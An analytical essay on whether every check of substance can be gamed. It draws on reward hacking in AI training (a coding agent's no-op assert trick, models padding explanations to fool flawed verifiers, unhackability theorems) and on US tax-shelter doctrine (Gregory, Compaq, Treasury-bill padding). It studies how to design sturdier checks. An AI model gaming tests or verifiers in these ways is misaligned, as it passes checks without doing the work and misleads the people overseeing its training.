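# The argument that every substance check becomes a new surface form

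## The argument and its terms

People who set rules or rewards mostly see outward signs. A tax authority sees contracts and bank transfers, and a company training an AI model sees the model's output. They want the substance behind those signs, such as a real business transaction or working software. The signs are surface form when someone can produce them without the substance they normally accompany. Once people learn to supply the form alone, the usual response is a substance check, a concrete procedure for testing whether the substance is there. According to the regress argument, any procedure concrete enough to carry out tests some features and ignores others, so it is itself a form, and an agent that gains by passing it will learn to produce the features it tests too. The same objection applies to each stricter check that replaces it.

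A small programming task can illustrate two rounds of the argument. Suppose an AI coding agent has to write an interpreter for Lua, a scripting language, and earns a reward if a set of test programs runs to the end. The test programs check their own results with "assert" statements, which stop a program with an error when a condition is false. The agent can pass by writing an interpreter in which assert does nothing. Every test program then finishes, even if the interpreter adds two and two and gets five. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep building on their own code, guards against this trick by including programs that must stop with an error.

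Suppose that in the next round, the new programs all fail at an obvious line, one asserting that 1 equals 2. An interpreter whose assert compares plain numbers and ignores everything else would pass both checks, even if its arithmetic were wrong. Each of these fake interpreters is a false accept, a case that passes a check although the substance is missing. A check's blind spot is the set of all its false accepts. Gaming means passing a check without supplying the substance, which machine-learning researchers call reward hacking.

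### Reward, policy and Goodhart's law

In reinforcement learning, a training program gives each attempt a number, called the reward, and adjusts the agent's policy so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, it is the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from an automatic verifier, such as a program that runs the model's code against tests.

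In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) write the objective of such training as the average reward. If the verifier accepts every correct response and some incorrect ones, this reward is p = p_G + p_H, where p_G is the probability of a correct response and p_H is the probability of a false accept. Training increases the sum, and the objective does not depend on how much of it comes from each term.

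The general worry is older than machine learning and is known as Goodhart's law, usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart made the point in 1975, in a paper on British monetary management for the Reserve Bank of Australia. He was concerned with statistical regularities that collapse once policymakers use them for control. Teaching to the test is the standard example. In 2024, Braganza and three co-authors proposed that the many cases from schools, economics and ecology share a mechanism and don't only look alike.

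David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divide Goodhart's law into the variants that *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists as regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Roughly, in the regressional variant, picking the highest scores also picks lucky errors; in the extremal, a correlation that holds in ordinary cases breaks at the extremes; in the causal, changing a measure doesn't change the outcome because the measure never caused it; and in the adversarial, an agent with its own aims deliberately exploits the measure. The regress argument is mostly about the adversarial variant, though a training process can produce the same result without any intent.

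### Three premises and three conclusions

Stated with some care, the argument has these premises:

1. Every check that anyone can carry out differs somewhere from the substance.
2. Optimization finds the difference.
3. Every repair is another such check.

People draw at least three conclusions from this argument, and often shift from one to another. The strongest is that no check ever works. A more moderate one is that no fixed check works against an optimizer that keeps getting stronger. The weakest is that each new check makes gaming harder without preventing it.

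The premises fall far short of showing that no check ever works. For that, optimization would have to find the difference at every level of pressure, including light pressure, and gaming would have to beat honest work every time. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) reports direct evidence against this, from an experiment in which a verifier picks the best of N candidate programs and N stands for optimization pressure. With a learned verifier, the true quality of the chosen program peaked near N = 512 and then fell to 0.104. With a verifier that executed the programs, quality was still rising at N = 2,048, the largest search reported, where it reached 0.831. A good check can therefore keep working across a wide range of pressure, though nobody has shown that it would do so without limit.

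The claim that no fixed check works against an ever stronger optimizer rests on the premises about the difference and about optimization. It doesn't need the premise about repairs, since a fixed check is never repaired. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), by the team that builds Alibaba's language models, argues for a version of this claim, that no fixed reward function stays effective as models improve. The claim is about what happens as the optimizer gets stronger without limit, and it is false for any check that has no blind spot or has one the optimizer can't reach.

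The claim that checks only make gaming harder depends on the premise about repairs. If an agent must pass every check, the blind spot of the whole group is the overlap of the separate blind spots. Adding a check can shrink the overlap but can't enlarge it, so the easiest remaining way to game the group gets harder or stays the same. (This fails if the verifier averages scores, because a high mark on one check can then make up for a low mark on another.) The AI researcher Beren Millidge takes roughly this view of checks, and the tax scholar Joseph Isenbergh had similar doubts about the doctrines that judges devised against tax avoidance. The word "only" matters in this claim, because making gaming harder is enough if the easiest way to game comes to take more effort than the honest job.

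### Rewards that no policy can hack

The strongest formal support for the premise that checks differ from the substance comes from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They take two reward functions, which one can read as the true reward and the proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns under each. The pair is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

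J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no two such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never scores the worse one higher.

Two rewards are trivially unhackable if one of them is constant across all policies or if both rank all policies identically. Skalse and colleagues proved that no other pair is unhackable on the set of all stochastic policies, meaning policies that may choose their actions by chance.

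The proof is short if the agent may toss a weighted coin at the start to choose a policy and then follow it throughout. Suppose the pair is unhackable and neither reward is constant. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. Let π_λ follow the best with probability λ and the worst otherwise. As λ rises from 0 to 1, the average of each reward rises steadily, so any policy π scores the same as some mixture π_α under the true reward and some mixture π_β under the proxy. If α is smaller than β, then for any δ between them, π_δ scores higher than π on the true reward and lower on the proxy, which contradicts the assumption that the pair is unhackable. The same happens if α is larger. So α equals β for every policy, and both rewards rank the policies in the same order.

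The result is harder to prove for policies without memory. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a newer proof for this case. The intuition is that unless the two averages always increase in the same direction, some small change to the policy raises one and lowers the other.

Random behavior can make a reversal possible. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, a cleaning robot's owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either always cleans a given room or never does, no reversal is possible. If it can choose at random, one is. A robot that cleans only the attic, and only half the time, averages 0.5 under both rewards. A robot that always cleans only the kitchen gets 0 from the proxy and 1 from the owner, so the proxy ranks it below the first robot even though the owner prefers it.

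The impossibility fails for some restricted sets of policies. On any finite set, including the set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment, every true reward can be paired with an unhackable reward that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* makes a small correction to this result by requiring that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) not all lie on one line. The impossibility also fails for some infinite sets that have no "volume" in the space of policies. It still holds for the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic policies, because both have volume.

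The theorem supports the regress argument less than it might seem to, because it does not show that every check differs from the substance. It allows a check that ranks everything as the true reward does. But if a check does differ, the theorem implies that on large sets of policies the difference could reverse a ranking. For software, the Qwen Team mentions a separate reason to expect differences in a footnote. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. A cautious procedure can still reject every program that it cannot show to have the property, though it will reject some good programs as well.

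The definition is also very strict. A single reversal between two terrible policies makes a pair hackable, even if no training run would produce a policy close to either. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the resulting notion of an unhackable proxy clearly too restrictive, and Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

### Is everything a proxy?

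The premise that every check differs from the substance can also become true by definition. The Qwen Team considers every verifier anyone can build a proxy for human intent. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, apply the term "proxy" to human ratings, AI judges and programmatic verifiers. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, counts user ratings, benchmark scores and passing unit tests as proxies. If "proxy" covers anything short of the intention itself, every check is one, and the premise doesn't help identify which checks will fail.

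Using the word "proxy" more narrowly makes it possible to test the complaint. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes a proxy that tracks only some of the features that matter, one that tracks all of them with a simpler formula, and one that tracks something else believed to correlate with the goal. For the first kind, Neth builds on a theorem of Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If resources are limited, every feature uses some of them, and the optimizer converges on a state that maximizes the proxy, then every feature the proxy leaves out ends at its lowest possible value. This is because, as long as an omitted feature is above its minimum, the optimizer can reduce it and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

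Even that does not necessarily make the outcome bad. In Neth's example, the goal is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the budget is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither feature below zero. Maximizing the proxy leads to a total of about 4.25, which is a loss if the starting point is x = y = 3, with a total of 6, but a small gain if it is x = y = 2, with a total of 4. Neth's condition for harm relative to the starting point is that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting point.

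So the complaint succeeds against the bare statement that every check is a proxy, but it does not apply to the more specific statement that a particular check ignores a particular feature and an agent can gain by dropping it. In the Lua example, the ignored feature is correct arithmetic, and one can write the program that drops it. If nobody can describe a false accept, or explain why one would be easy to produce, calling the check a proxy is not evidence of anything.

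### When optimization finds the difference

The premise about optimization is conditional too. Moya and colleagues hold an imperfect verifier fixed and ask when training against it makes things worse. Let s be the share of accepted responses that are false accepts. The probability of a correct response is then p(1 − s), and it falls while reward rises exactly when

p · (growth rate of s) > (1 − s) · (growth rate of p).

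The left side is the correctness lost as false accepts make up more of the accepted responses. The right side is the correctness gained as more responses pass. Either side can be larger, and which one is larger can change during training. In a simple simulated task, reward and correctness improved together when s started at 0.1. When s started at 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and when s started at 0.5, correctness fell throughout.

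They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with a wrong beginning and the right ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had first trained the model on examples of which 30% were wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The result therefore shows how much training can amplify a trick the model has already learned, but provides little evidence about how readily a model would discover one.

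In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained the same model against several deliberately flawed verifiers to compare different kinds of flaw. The model had to explain why an access rule allowed or blocked a request by citing the features responsible, and the researchers could compute exactly which features mattered. One verifier rewarded citing enough features to settle the decision but did not penalize extra ones. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three were enough. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

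Other flaws had different effects. A verifier that checked only whether the explanation gave the right decision was soon giving every explanation full marks, so 137 of 150 training steps carried no learning signal. It missed a great deal, but the model could gain nothing by exploiting this further because its scores were already at the maximum. A verifier that confused closely related features reversed few rankings, and the model did not learn to game it. Arunkumar and colleagues class this flaw as harmless, which may be slightly generous. Its two runs ended at true scores of 0.844 and 0.806, well above the start, while runs with the exact reward reached 0.838 and 0.905.

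This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which guarantees that a reversal exists somewhere but not that training reaches it. A difference seems to matter when the check scores some behaviour too highly, the agent can reach that behaviour, and moving toward it is still rewarded.

### What gaming has to cost

"Still pays" can be made exact. Let R be the reward for passing, h the cost of honest work, g the cost of gaming, q the chance that a gaming agent is caught, and F the penalty if it is. An honest agent nets R − h. A gaming agent keeps R with probability 1 − q, pays F with probability q, and spends g either way. Honest work pays at least as well when

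R − h ≥ (1 − q)R − qF − g,

which rearranges to h − g ≤ q(R + F).

The left side is what an agent saves by gaming, and the right side is what it expects to lose. Suppose a job pays 10, costs 6 to do honestly and costs 1 to fake. With no penalty beyond losing the reward, the checker has to catch half of all fakes. With a penalty of 40, catching one in ten is enough. If faking costs as much as the honest job, the inequality holds even when nobody is caught. This all assumes that honest work always passes and that agents care only about averages. If the check sometimes rejects good work, the expected loss from gaming has to exceed the saving by a larger margin.

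Four kinds of repair recur, and they act on different parts of the inequality:

- A hidden check is one whose content the agent does not see before it acts, so that faking has to cover more possibilities and g goes up.
- Diverse checks are several checks that differ in method or source, in the hope that what fools one will not fool the rest.
- A revised check is one that its designers change after they find out how agents are gaming it, which removes tricks that used to be cheap.
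- A randomized check is one whose occurrence or content the checker draws by chance after the agent has acted, so that a small q can suffice if F is large.

All of these can fail because they lack information. Moya and colleagues prove that the complete record of a training run, with every response and every verdict, looks statistically the same whether or not some accepted responses are wrong. Studying the old verifier's verdicts more closely therefore cannot reveal its false accepts, and a repair needs outside knowledge. When they audited a quarter of the accepted responses in the digit task and corrected the training accordingly, 95.2% of responses on test prompts were correct. But the audits in that experiment gave the true answer by construction, and the regress argument disputes that anyone can get such an audit.

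The inequality also fits some agents better than others. A company choosing a tax shelter can estimate every term in it. A model in training has no expenses, and the nearest thing to g is how rarely its attempts find a trick that works. In this sense, g falls as the model gets more capable or makes more attempts, and it can drop sharply after a single success, because training then makes the model more likely to repeat the trick.

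## Tax law: the profit test that shelters learned to pass

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the stock of United Mortgage, which owned 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She wanted to sell the Monitor shares and keep the money. If United Mortgage had handed her the shares directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend, so she took another route, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). On September 18 she set up a new company, Averill. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its stock to Gregory. On September 24 she dissolved Averill, took its only assets, the Monitor shares, and sold them for $133,333.33. She subtracted a cost of $57,325.45 and reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax than on a dividend.

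All of this fitted the words of the Revenue Act of 1928, under which shareholders owed no tax when they received stock as part of a "plan of reorganization". A reorganization included any transfer of assets from one corporation to another if the first corporation or its stockholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred assets to Averill, and its only stockholder controlled Averill. The Board of Tax Appeals ruled for Gregory. An appeals court reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the reversal.

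The justices accepted that Averill was a valid corporation and that taxpayers may reduce their taxes by any means the law permits. They put Gregory's motive aside and looked at what had happened. They read the statute as requiring a reorganization to reorganize some business, and Averill had none. It held some shares for three days and passed them on. Learned Hand, the appeals court judge, had already written that one can't apply a rule, however detailed, without considering its setting. His point is close to the regress argument's claim that every written check leaves something out.

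The decision left open how much business would have been enough. Averill failed on facts that the next taxpayer could change, for example by keeping the company in existence for a year and giving it an office and a small trade. *Economic Substance Doctrine* (Wells, 2010) quotes Judge Richard Posner, who thought a win for Gregory would have led to a flurry of "sterile reorganizations" unless Congress amended the statute. Congress amended it even though Gregory lost.

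### From business purpose to pretax profit

Later courts wanted something easier to check than business purpose, and many settled on profit. In *Goldstein v. Commissioner* (1966), an appeals court refused interest deductions for transactions with no realistic expectation of economic profit. The usual test became whether a deal had a reasonable chance of making money before income tax. The idea is that someone who expects a pre-tax loss is probably paying for the tax benefit, while an expected profit may be an ordinary reason to invest. The test is part of the broader economic substance doctrine, which lets courts refuse tax benefits even when a deal complies with the literal terms of the tax code.

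Pretax profit is only a proxy for substance, so a profit test can allow shelters and disallow legitimate deals. Alvin Warren pointed out in 1981 that it disallows some deals that Congress wanted. If Congress offers a tax credit for an unprofitable kind of energy project, investors will accept lower, perhaps even negative, pretax returns, and a strict profit test would then disallow the credit for the projects Congress meant to encourage. Courts avoid this by exempting benefits that Congress intended, but it is often hard to work out what Congress intended.

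Warren also saw that the profit threshold was arbitrary. A deal with one dollar of pretax profit passes even if tax savings account for nearly all of its value. Requiring a full market return would also be wrong, because market prices already reflect tax advantages, and any threshold in between would be as arbitrary as zero. Warren still supported zero because it was simple. O'Reilly (2010), in *Economics & Economic Substance*, goes further, arguing that the test has no basis in economics and that its supporters picked out a feature shared by unappealing deals in famous cases.

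Courts also disagreed about how to combine profit with purpose. According to Wells, some courts upheld a deal only if it had both economic substance and a business purpose, while others upheld it if it had either. Still others treated the two as related factors, with no fixed formula. Some judges accepted any potential profit, and others wanted a profit that was more than insignificant compared with the tax benefit.

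### One dividend, two profits

Even a concrete test like pretax profit depends on what one counts. In O'Reilly's example, a corporation buys foreign stock for $1,000,000 just before the stock pays a $100,000 dividend. The foreign government withholds $15,000 of the dividend as tax. The corporation then quickly resells the stock, without the right to the dividend, for $915,000.

The corporation spends $1,000,000 and receives $1,015,000, for a pretax profit of $15,000. If the foreign tax counts as an ordinary cost, the profit is zero, and any brokerage fee turns it into a loss.

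The price falls by only $85,000 because the sellers can't use the credit that the United States gives for foreign tax. In one of the real cases, the shares came from tax-exempt American investors such as pension funds. A pension fund pays the foreign tax on its dividend but owes no U.S. tax for the credit to reduce, so a $100,000 dividend is worth $85,000 to it. A taxable corporation that pays $85,000 for the same dividend gets $85,000 in cash and a $15,000 credit against its U.S. tax.

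O'Reilly's corporation pays tax at 34%. It owes $34,000 on the dividend but takes the $15,000 credit, and its $85,000 loss on the stock saves $28,900 in tax on gains it made elsewhere. Its profit after all taxes is $9,900. The U.S. Treasury loses the same amount, because the credit and the saving on other gains add up to $43,900 and the tax on the dividend is only $34,000. The foreign government gets the same $15,000 it would have got from the pension fund, so the deal only moves $9,900 from the Treasury to the corporation.

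The computer maker Compaq did this on a large scale in September 1992. According to the Fifth Circuit's *Compaq Computer Corporation and Subsidiaries versus Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2001), Compaq had a capital gain of about $231.7 million from selling stock in another company, and an investment firm called Twenty-First Securities offered a way to shelter part of it. Compaq's treasurer and assistant treasurer attended a one-hour meeting, and the assistant treasurer telephoned one reference and looked at a spreadsheet from Twenty-First. Twenty-First then bought Compaq ten million receipts for shares of Royal Dutch Petroleum and sold them back to the same seller, in 23 purchases and 23 resales that took a little over an hour. Graber adds in *Can the Battle Be Won?* that Twenty-First used special next-day settlement for the purchases and ordinary settlement for the resales, so that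 Compaq owned the receipts on the day that determined who got the dividend.

Compaq received a dividend of about $22.5 million, from which Royal Dutch withheld about $3.4 million for the Dutch government. Compaq lost about $20.7 million on the trades, including fees. The Tax Court subtracted this loss from the $19.2 million Compaq received after the Dutch tax and found that Compaq had lost about $1.5 million overall. It disallowed the tax benefits and upheld a penalty for negligence. The Fifth Circuit subtracted the same loss from the full dividend and found a pretax profit of about $1.9 million. It accused the tax authorities of trying to "stack the deck" by counting the Dutch tax as a cost without counting the U.S. credit as a benefit. The judges thought a court should count all tax effects or none, and that Compaq made a profit either way.

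Six months earlier, the Eighth Circuit had reached the same result for an Iowa electric utility in *IES Industries, Inc. v. United States* (2001). IES had reported nearly $90.8 million of dividends from such trades, claimed more than $13.5 million in foreign tax credits, and wanted to use more than $82.7 million of losses against earlier capital gains. It stopped trading after 1992, by which time it had enough losses to offset all those gains. The judges nonetheless held that the whole dividend, including the part withheld for tax, was income to IES, and that the trades had therefore made a profit. They also noted that the other parties were independent businesses, that IES had consulted its accountants and lawyers, and that some risk remained, however small.

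The Fifth Circuit's demand for consistency is reasonable as accounting, but it doesn't explain where the profit came from. The judges observed that the United States lost $2.7 million only because the Netherlands gained $3.4 million. In IES's trades, which the government conceded were identical to Compaq's, the tax-exempt lenders would have paid the foreign tax anyway. If the same was true of Compaq's shares, the Netherlands gained nothing from the deal. Michael Knoll, whom O'Reilly discusses, agrees with the Fifth Circuit that a foreign tax is a tax, but he still finds no pretax profit. The expected tax had already lowered the stock's price, he argues, so a true pretax calculation would have to use the higher price the stock would have had without the tax.

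Congress had already dealt with these trades in 1997 by setting a minimum holding period rather than a profit test. Investors had to hold such shares for at least sixteen days around the dividend date before they could claim the foreign tax credit. The Eighth Circuit expected this to make the trades much less attractive. A company that had been exposed to price changes for hours would now be exposed for more than two weeks, which makes gaming the rule riskier. The rule covers only credits for foreign tax on dividends, so it has no effect on other shelters.

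### Passing the test with Treasury bills

Compaq's deal showed a profit because of a dispute about accounting, but the tax lawyer David Hariton described a way to show one without any dispute. According to O'Reilly, Hariton argued in 2006 that taxpayers can get around a pretax profit test by adding a capital investment to the deal. Hariton had written earlier that profit is easy to manipulate because it depends only on how much of its own money the taxpayer puts in and for how long.

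Suppose a shelter saves a company $3 million in tax and loses $200,000 before tax, mostly in fees. On its own, it fails the profit test. The company then puts $10 million of Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the government, into the same partnership. At 4%, the bills earn $400,000 in a year, so the partnership as a whole shows a pretax profit of $200,000.

A stricter judge might demand a profit that is large compared with the tax saved. The company can then add more bills. If the shelter loses L before tax and saves T, and the required profit is a fraction k of T, the company needs bills worth (L + kT)/r, where r is the interest rate for the period. Suppose also that the company gives up a quarter of a percentage point a year by holding bills instead of its usual short-term investments. The invented shelter then has these costs:

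| Required pretax profit | Bills needed | Yearly cost of holding them |
|---|---|---|
| Just above zero | Just over $5 million | About $12,500 |
| 10% of the tax saved | $12.5 million | $31,250 |
| 50% of the tax saved | $42.5 million | $106,250 |
| All of the tax saved | $80 million | $200,000 |

Satisfying even the strictest rule in the table costs the company $200,000 and saves it $3 million in tax. The bills are a real investment that earns interest, and the company would probably have held something similar anyway. The test therefore measures how much spare capital a taxpayer has. A small company without $80 million would fail, and borrowing the money wouldn't help, because the interest on the loan would count as a cost and use up the profit.

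Raising the threshold is a poor answer to this trick. A judge can do better by separating the Treasury bills from the rest of the deal and testing only the part that produced the tax benefit. That part still loses $200,000, however many bills the company adds. Hariton suggested instead requiring an economic risk that is unique to the deal and significant compared with the tax benefits. Treasury bills carry almost no risk, so adding them would not help a deal meet this requirement. A company could still add a risky investment, and a court would then have to decide whether the risk really belonged to the deal.

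### Where one deal ends

The bills are easy to separate from the shelter because they have nothing to do with it. A more careful planner will combine the tax-saving step with something the business needs. Burke's *Reframing Economic Substance* (2011) compares two cases in which companies did this.

Coltec, a manufacturer facing asbestos claims, gave a subsidiary a promissory note and responsibility for the claims in exchange for stock. The stock's cost for tax purposes was the full amount of the note, with nothing subtracted for the claims. Because the claims made the stock worth little, Coltec reported a loss of $380 million when it sold the stock. Coltec said it wanted the subsidiary to manage the asbestos litigation, but in 2006 the appeals court treated that as a separate matter. The court tested only the exchange that had given the stock its high tax cost, found no purpose in it except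 saving tax, and disallowed the loss.

Shell's subsidiaries put oil properties with a high tax basis and a low value into a new company, along with assets that produced income. The new company raised $164 million from outside investors, and Shell claimed a large loss when it sold stock in the company. In 2008 a district court upheld Shell's tax treatment of the deal, finding that raising cash and managing assets were real business aims.

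Burke doubts that the outside money in Shell's deal had much to do with the loss-making properties, and thinks another court might well have ruled the other way. Burke finds that it is often impossible to predict how a second court would treat nearly the same facts. Judges who look only at the step that saves tax almost always rule against the taxpayer, because that step has no other purpose. But if they consider the whole business plan, a company can protect nearly any step by making it part of something useful.

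Hariton, an early supporter of the doctrine, wants courts to start with everything that someone might reasonably propose to a taxpayer as one undertaking. Otherwise, Hariton argues, ordinary tax planning is never safe. Burke prefers to let courts divide deals when they need to. Walter Blum observed in 1967 that such cases often depend on how closely the step is related to the business aim. This is a sensible consideration, but it requires judgment, and a company can make the relation look closer than it is. The regress has moved from the profit figure to the boundary of the deal. Even so, the planner now has to find a useful business project that fits the shelter, which is much harder than buying bills.

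### Is a leaky test worth having?

Joseph Isenbergh thought all this effort had achieved very little. In a 1982 article that O'Reilly quotes, he could hardly think of "a single case that has ever permanently staunched any fissure" in the tax laws. In this view, tax lawyers are the ones who gain from extra layers of judge-made doctrine, because their clients need help finding a way through them.

Isenbergh's point is strong against anyone who expects a court decision to close a gap for good, but weaker against someone who only wants fewer shelters. Daniel Shaviro and David Weisbach, two law professors who criticized the Fifth Circuit's ruling in *Compaq*, readily admit that pretax profit measures nothing of ultimate importance. They call the doctrines "rough sorting devices" for telling harmful tax deals from real business. If most shelters fail the test and most ordinary deals pass it, the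 test can be useful even though people sometimes get around it.

Shaviro also defended the effort it takes to get around economic substance rules, arguing in 2000 that this friction makes some taxpayers give up. Shaviro's 2007 article in defense of "requiring back-flips" added that without such rules taxpayers could claim whatever losses they liked and ignore whatever gains they liked. O'Reilly replies that one might as well require an animal sacrifice, which would also deter some taxpayers and leave the others performing a rite that nobody wants.

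Whether friction is worthwhile depends on how many people it stops. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new requirement adds $300,000 to the cost of a shelter that ten companies could use. Nine of them would save only $200,000 each, so they give up, and the Treasury keeps $1.8 million. The tenth would save $2 million, so it goes ahead and wastes $300,000. The $1.8 million only changes hands, so it isn't itself a gain to society, but it lets the government collect less from other taxes. If those taxes do 30 cents of economic harm for each dollar raised, the requirement prevents $540,000 of harm at a cost of $300,000. If only four companies give up and six go ahead, the requirement prevents $240,000 of harm and wastes $1.8 million. Shaviro used a measure of this kind and concluded that the doctrine plausibly does more good than harm, a conclusion O'Reilly ironically calls "robust".

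The argument from friction supports some requirements better than others. Holding Treasury bills costs so little that requiring it would deter hardly any company with enough capital. A sixteen-day holding period imposes a risk that some companies will refuse to take.

Weisbach (2001), in *The Failure of Disclosure as an Approach to Shelters*, argues for much stronger doctrines. Someone who avoids a dollar of tax leaves other people to pay it, so the ideal amount of tax planning would be close to none. Doctrines can only go so far, however, because courts can't see what a taxpayer would have done without the planning. A stronger doctrine makes avoidance less attractive, but it also leads taxpayers to rearrange their affairs wastefully to stay clear of it. Weisbach would strengthen the doctrine until the extra waste outweighs the extra avoidance it prevents.

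### Judging a deal afterwards

Peter Canellos, a tax practitioner, thought promoters were foolish to worry about the profit figure. Once a judge sees a deal as a shelter, Canellos wrote, the taxpayer loses. Weisbach summarizes the signs by which Canellos recognizes shelters: they exist mainly to reduce tax, specialized promoters sell them, outside parties often join only to make them work, and everyone follows a script. If judges can see these signs, the law needs only disclosure and penalties, not a better formula, so that shelters come before a judge more often and cost more when they fail.

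Weisbach doubts that judges are so perceptive and lists several cases. In *Chamberlin* (1953), a company gave its shareholders preferred stock, and two days later nearly all of them sold it to two insurance companies under a deal negotiated beforehand. The company was expected to buy the stock back within seven years. In effect, the shareholders had taken cash out of the company through the insurers and turned a dividend into a capital gain, yet the court accepted it and Congress had to change the law. In *NIPSCO* (1995), a company borrowed in Europe through a shell subsidiary in the Netherlands Antilles to avoid a withholding tax, and won. The taxpayer also won in *Cottage Savings* (1991), where, in Weisbach's view, nothing happened except for tax purposes.

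*Compaq* is also awkward for Canellos. A promoter sold the deal, chose the other party and set the prices, and Compaq still won on appeal. Canellos had placed such deals in a "hinterland" between aggressive planning and shelters, so the result doesn't refute the claim about clear shelters. But it suggests the claim is hard to test, since people can always say afterwards that a shelter that won wasn't a clear one.

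An open-ended standard still has advantages over a published formula. Taxpayers must commit to a deal before they know what a judge will hold against them, so the standard works partly as a hidden check. A judge can also reject a new trick in the first case that involves it, whereas Congress usually changes the rules only for later deals. Joseph Bankman has argued that closing shelters one at a time even adds to demand, because customers then need new ones.

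But judges publish their reasons, and planners can read them. Someone designing a shelter after *IES* and *Compaq* would know to trade on a public market, deal with independent parties, leave in a little risk and keep a file of professional advice. A planner can do each of these without any business reason for the deal. Doing them doesn't guarantee success, because a later judge can still reject the shelter. Because the standard isn't fixed, it avoids the objection that a fixed check must eventually fail, but not the broader objection that someone can learn to imitate whatever a judge looks for.

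It is hard to tell from decided cases how often this happens, because they include only deals that the tax authorities found and challenged. Nobody can count the shelters that companies rejected because a lawyer was worried about the doctrine. Bankman believed that the doctrine discourages shelters, because companies don't like taking on risk to get a tax benefit. O'Reilly considers the evidence for such claims mostly anecdotal.

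The loss of certainty is easier to see. *Time for an Economic Substance Opinion* (2006) describes how the Tax Court decided two cases for the government in 2005, and how four different appeals courts then reversed rulings for taxpayers within seven months in 2006. All four criticized, at least implicitly, the way the lower courts had applied the doctrine. A company that planned a deal in 2004 could reasonably have expected a different answer from the one it got. Wells also raises a question of fairness, since the state takes taxes by force and people should be able to rely on the plain meaning of the law that authorizes them. But honoring every gap in the law rewards those who can afford to look for gaps. The trial judge in Coltec's case even suggested that the doctrine violated the separation of powers, but the appeals court rejected this.

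Weisbach is less troubled by uncertainty, since businesses already live with it about the weather and negligence law, and it isn't obvious that uncertainty about tax is worse. That seems right for people shopping for a shelter, since a little doubt may usefully deter them, but it is less reassuring for a company whose ordinary deal happens to look like a shelter.

### Section 7701(o)

Congress wrote the doctrine into the tax code in March 2010, as section 7701(o), after years of debate. Graber had warned in 2000 that a written version might reopen old loopholes or create new ones. Also in 2000, the New York State Bar Association's *Tax Section Report 977* criticized a test proposed by the Treasury because, read literally, it did not reliably identify abusive deals and covered more deals than the Treasury presumably intended.

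The statute applies to transactions after March 30, 2010. A transaction now has economic substance only if both of these are true:

- It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from federal income tax effects.
- The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it, apart from federal income tax effects.

This ended the practice of accepting a deal that met only one of the conditions. Pretax profit still counts in a deal's favor, but only if its expected present value is substantial compared with the expected tax benefits.

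That change alone might not have stopped Compaq. By the Fifth Circuit's figures, Compaq made a pretax profit of about $1.9 million and the Treasury lost about $2.7 million, so the profit was roughly 70% of the tax benefit, which is hard to call insubstantial. In O'Reilly's simplified example, the $15,000 profit is larger than the $9,900 net tax benefit. A more useful clause requires the Treasury to write regulations that treat foreign taxes as expenses "in appropriate cases". Counting the foreign tax as an expense eliminates both profits.

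The table above suggests that the higher threshold does little about Treasury bills either. The better defense is in the congressional staff's explanation of the law. Burke reports that the staff endorse separating activities that have real aims from an unrelated item that only avoids tax. They cite Coltec's case with approval. Burke thinks the statute would probably also strengthen the government's position in a case like Shell's.

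Congress added a penalty of 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't adequately disclose the deal. Taxpayers can't avoid it by showing reasonable cause, so a lawyer's favorable opinion no longer protects them. For the invented shelter with $10 million of bills, the fees and the bills cost $225,000, which leaves $2,775,000 of the $3 million tax saving. Without a penalty, the shelter is profitable on average unless the chance of losing the tax benefit exceeds about 93%. The 20% penalty lowers that threshold to about 77%, and the 40% penalty lowers it to about 66%. These figures leave out interest and legal costs, and the chance of losing takes into account the chance of being audited at all. A company that expects to win, or expects not to be audited, could still find the shelter attractive.

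Congress applied the two conditions only to a transaction "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and Wells notes that the statute contains no explicit rules for deciding which transactions those are. The New York State Bar Association did not regard the statute as a "sea change" in the doctrine's scope, but it wanted more guidance because an automatic penalty works like a much higher tax rate on any deal to which a court applies the doctrine.

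## Coding agents and hidden tests

A tax planner can read what earlier judges objected to, so a legal standard is only partly hidden. Programmers can hide a check more thoroughly by keeping some tests in files that a coding agent never sees.

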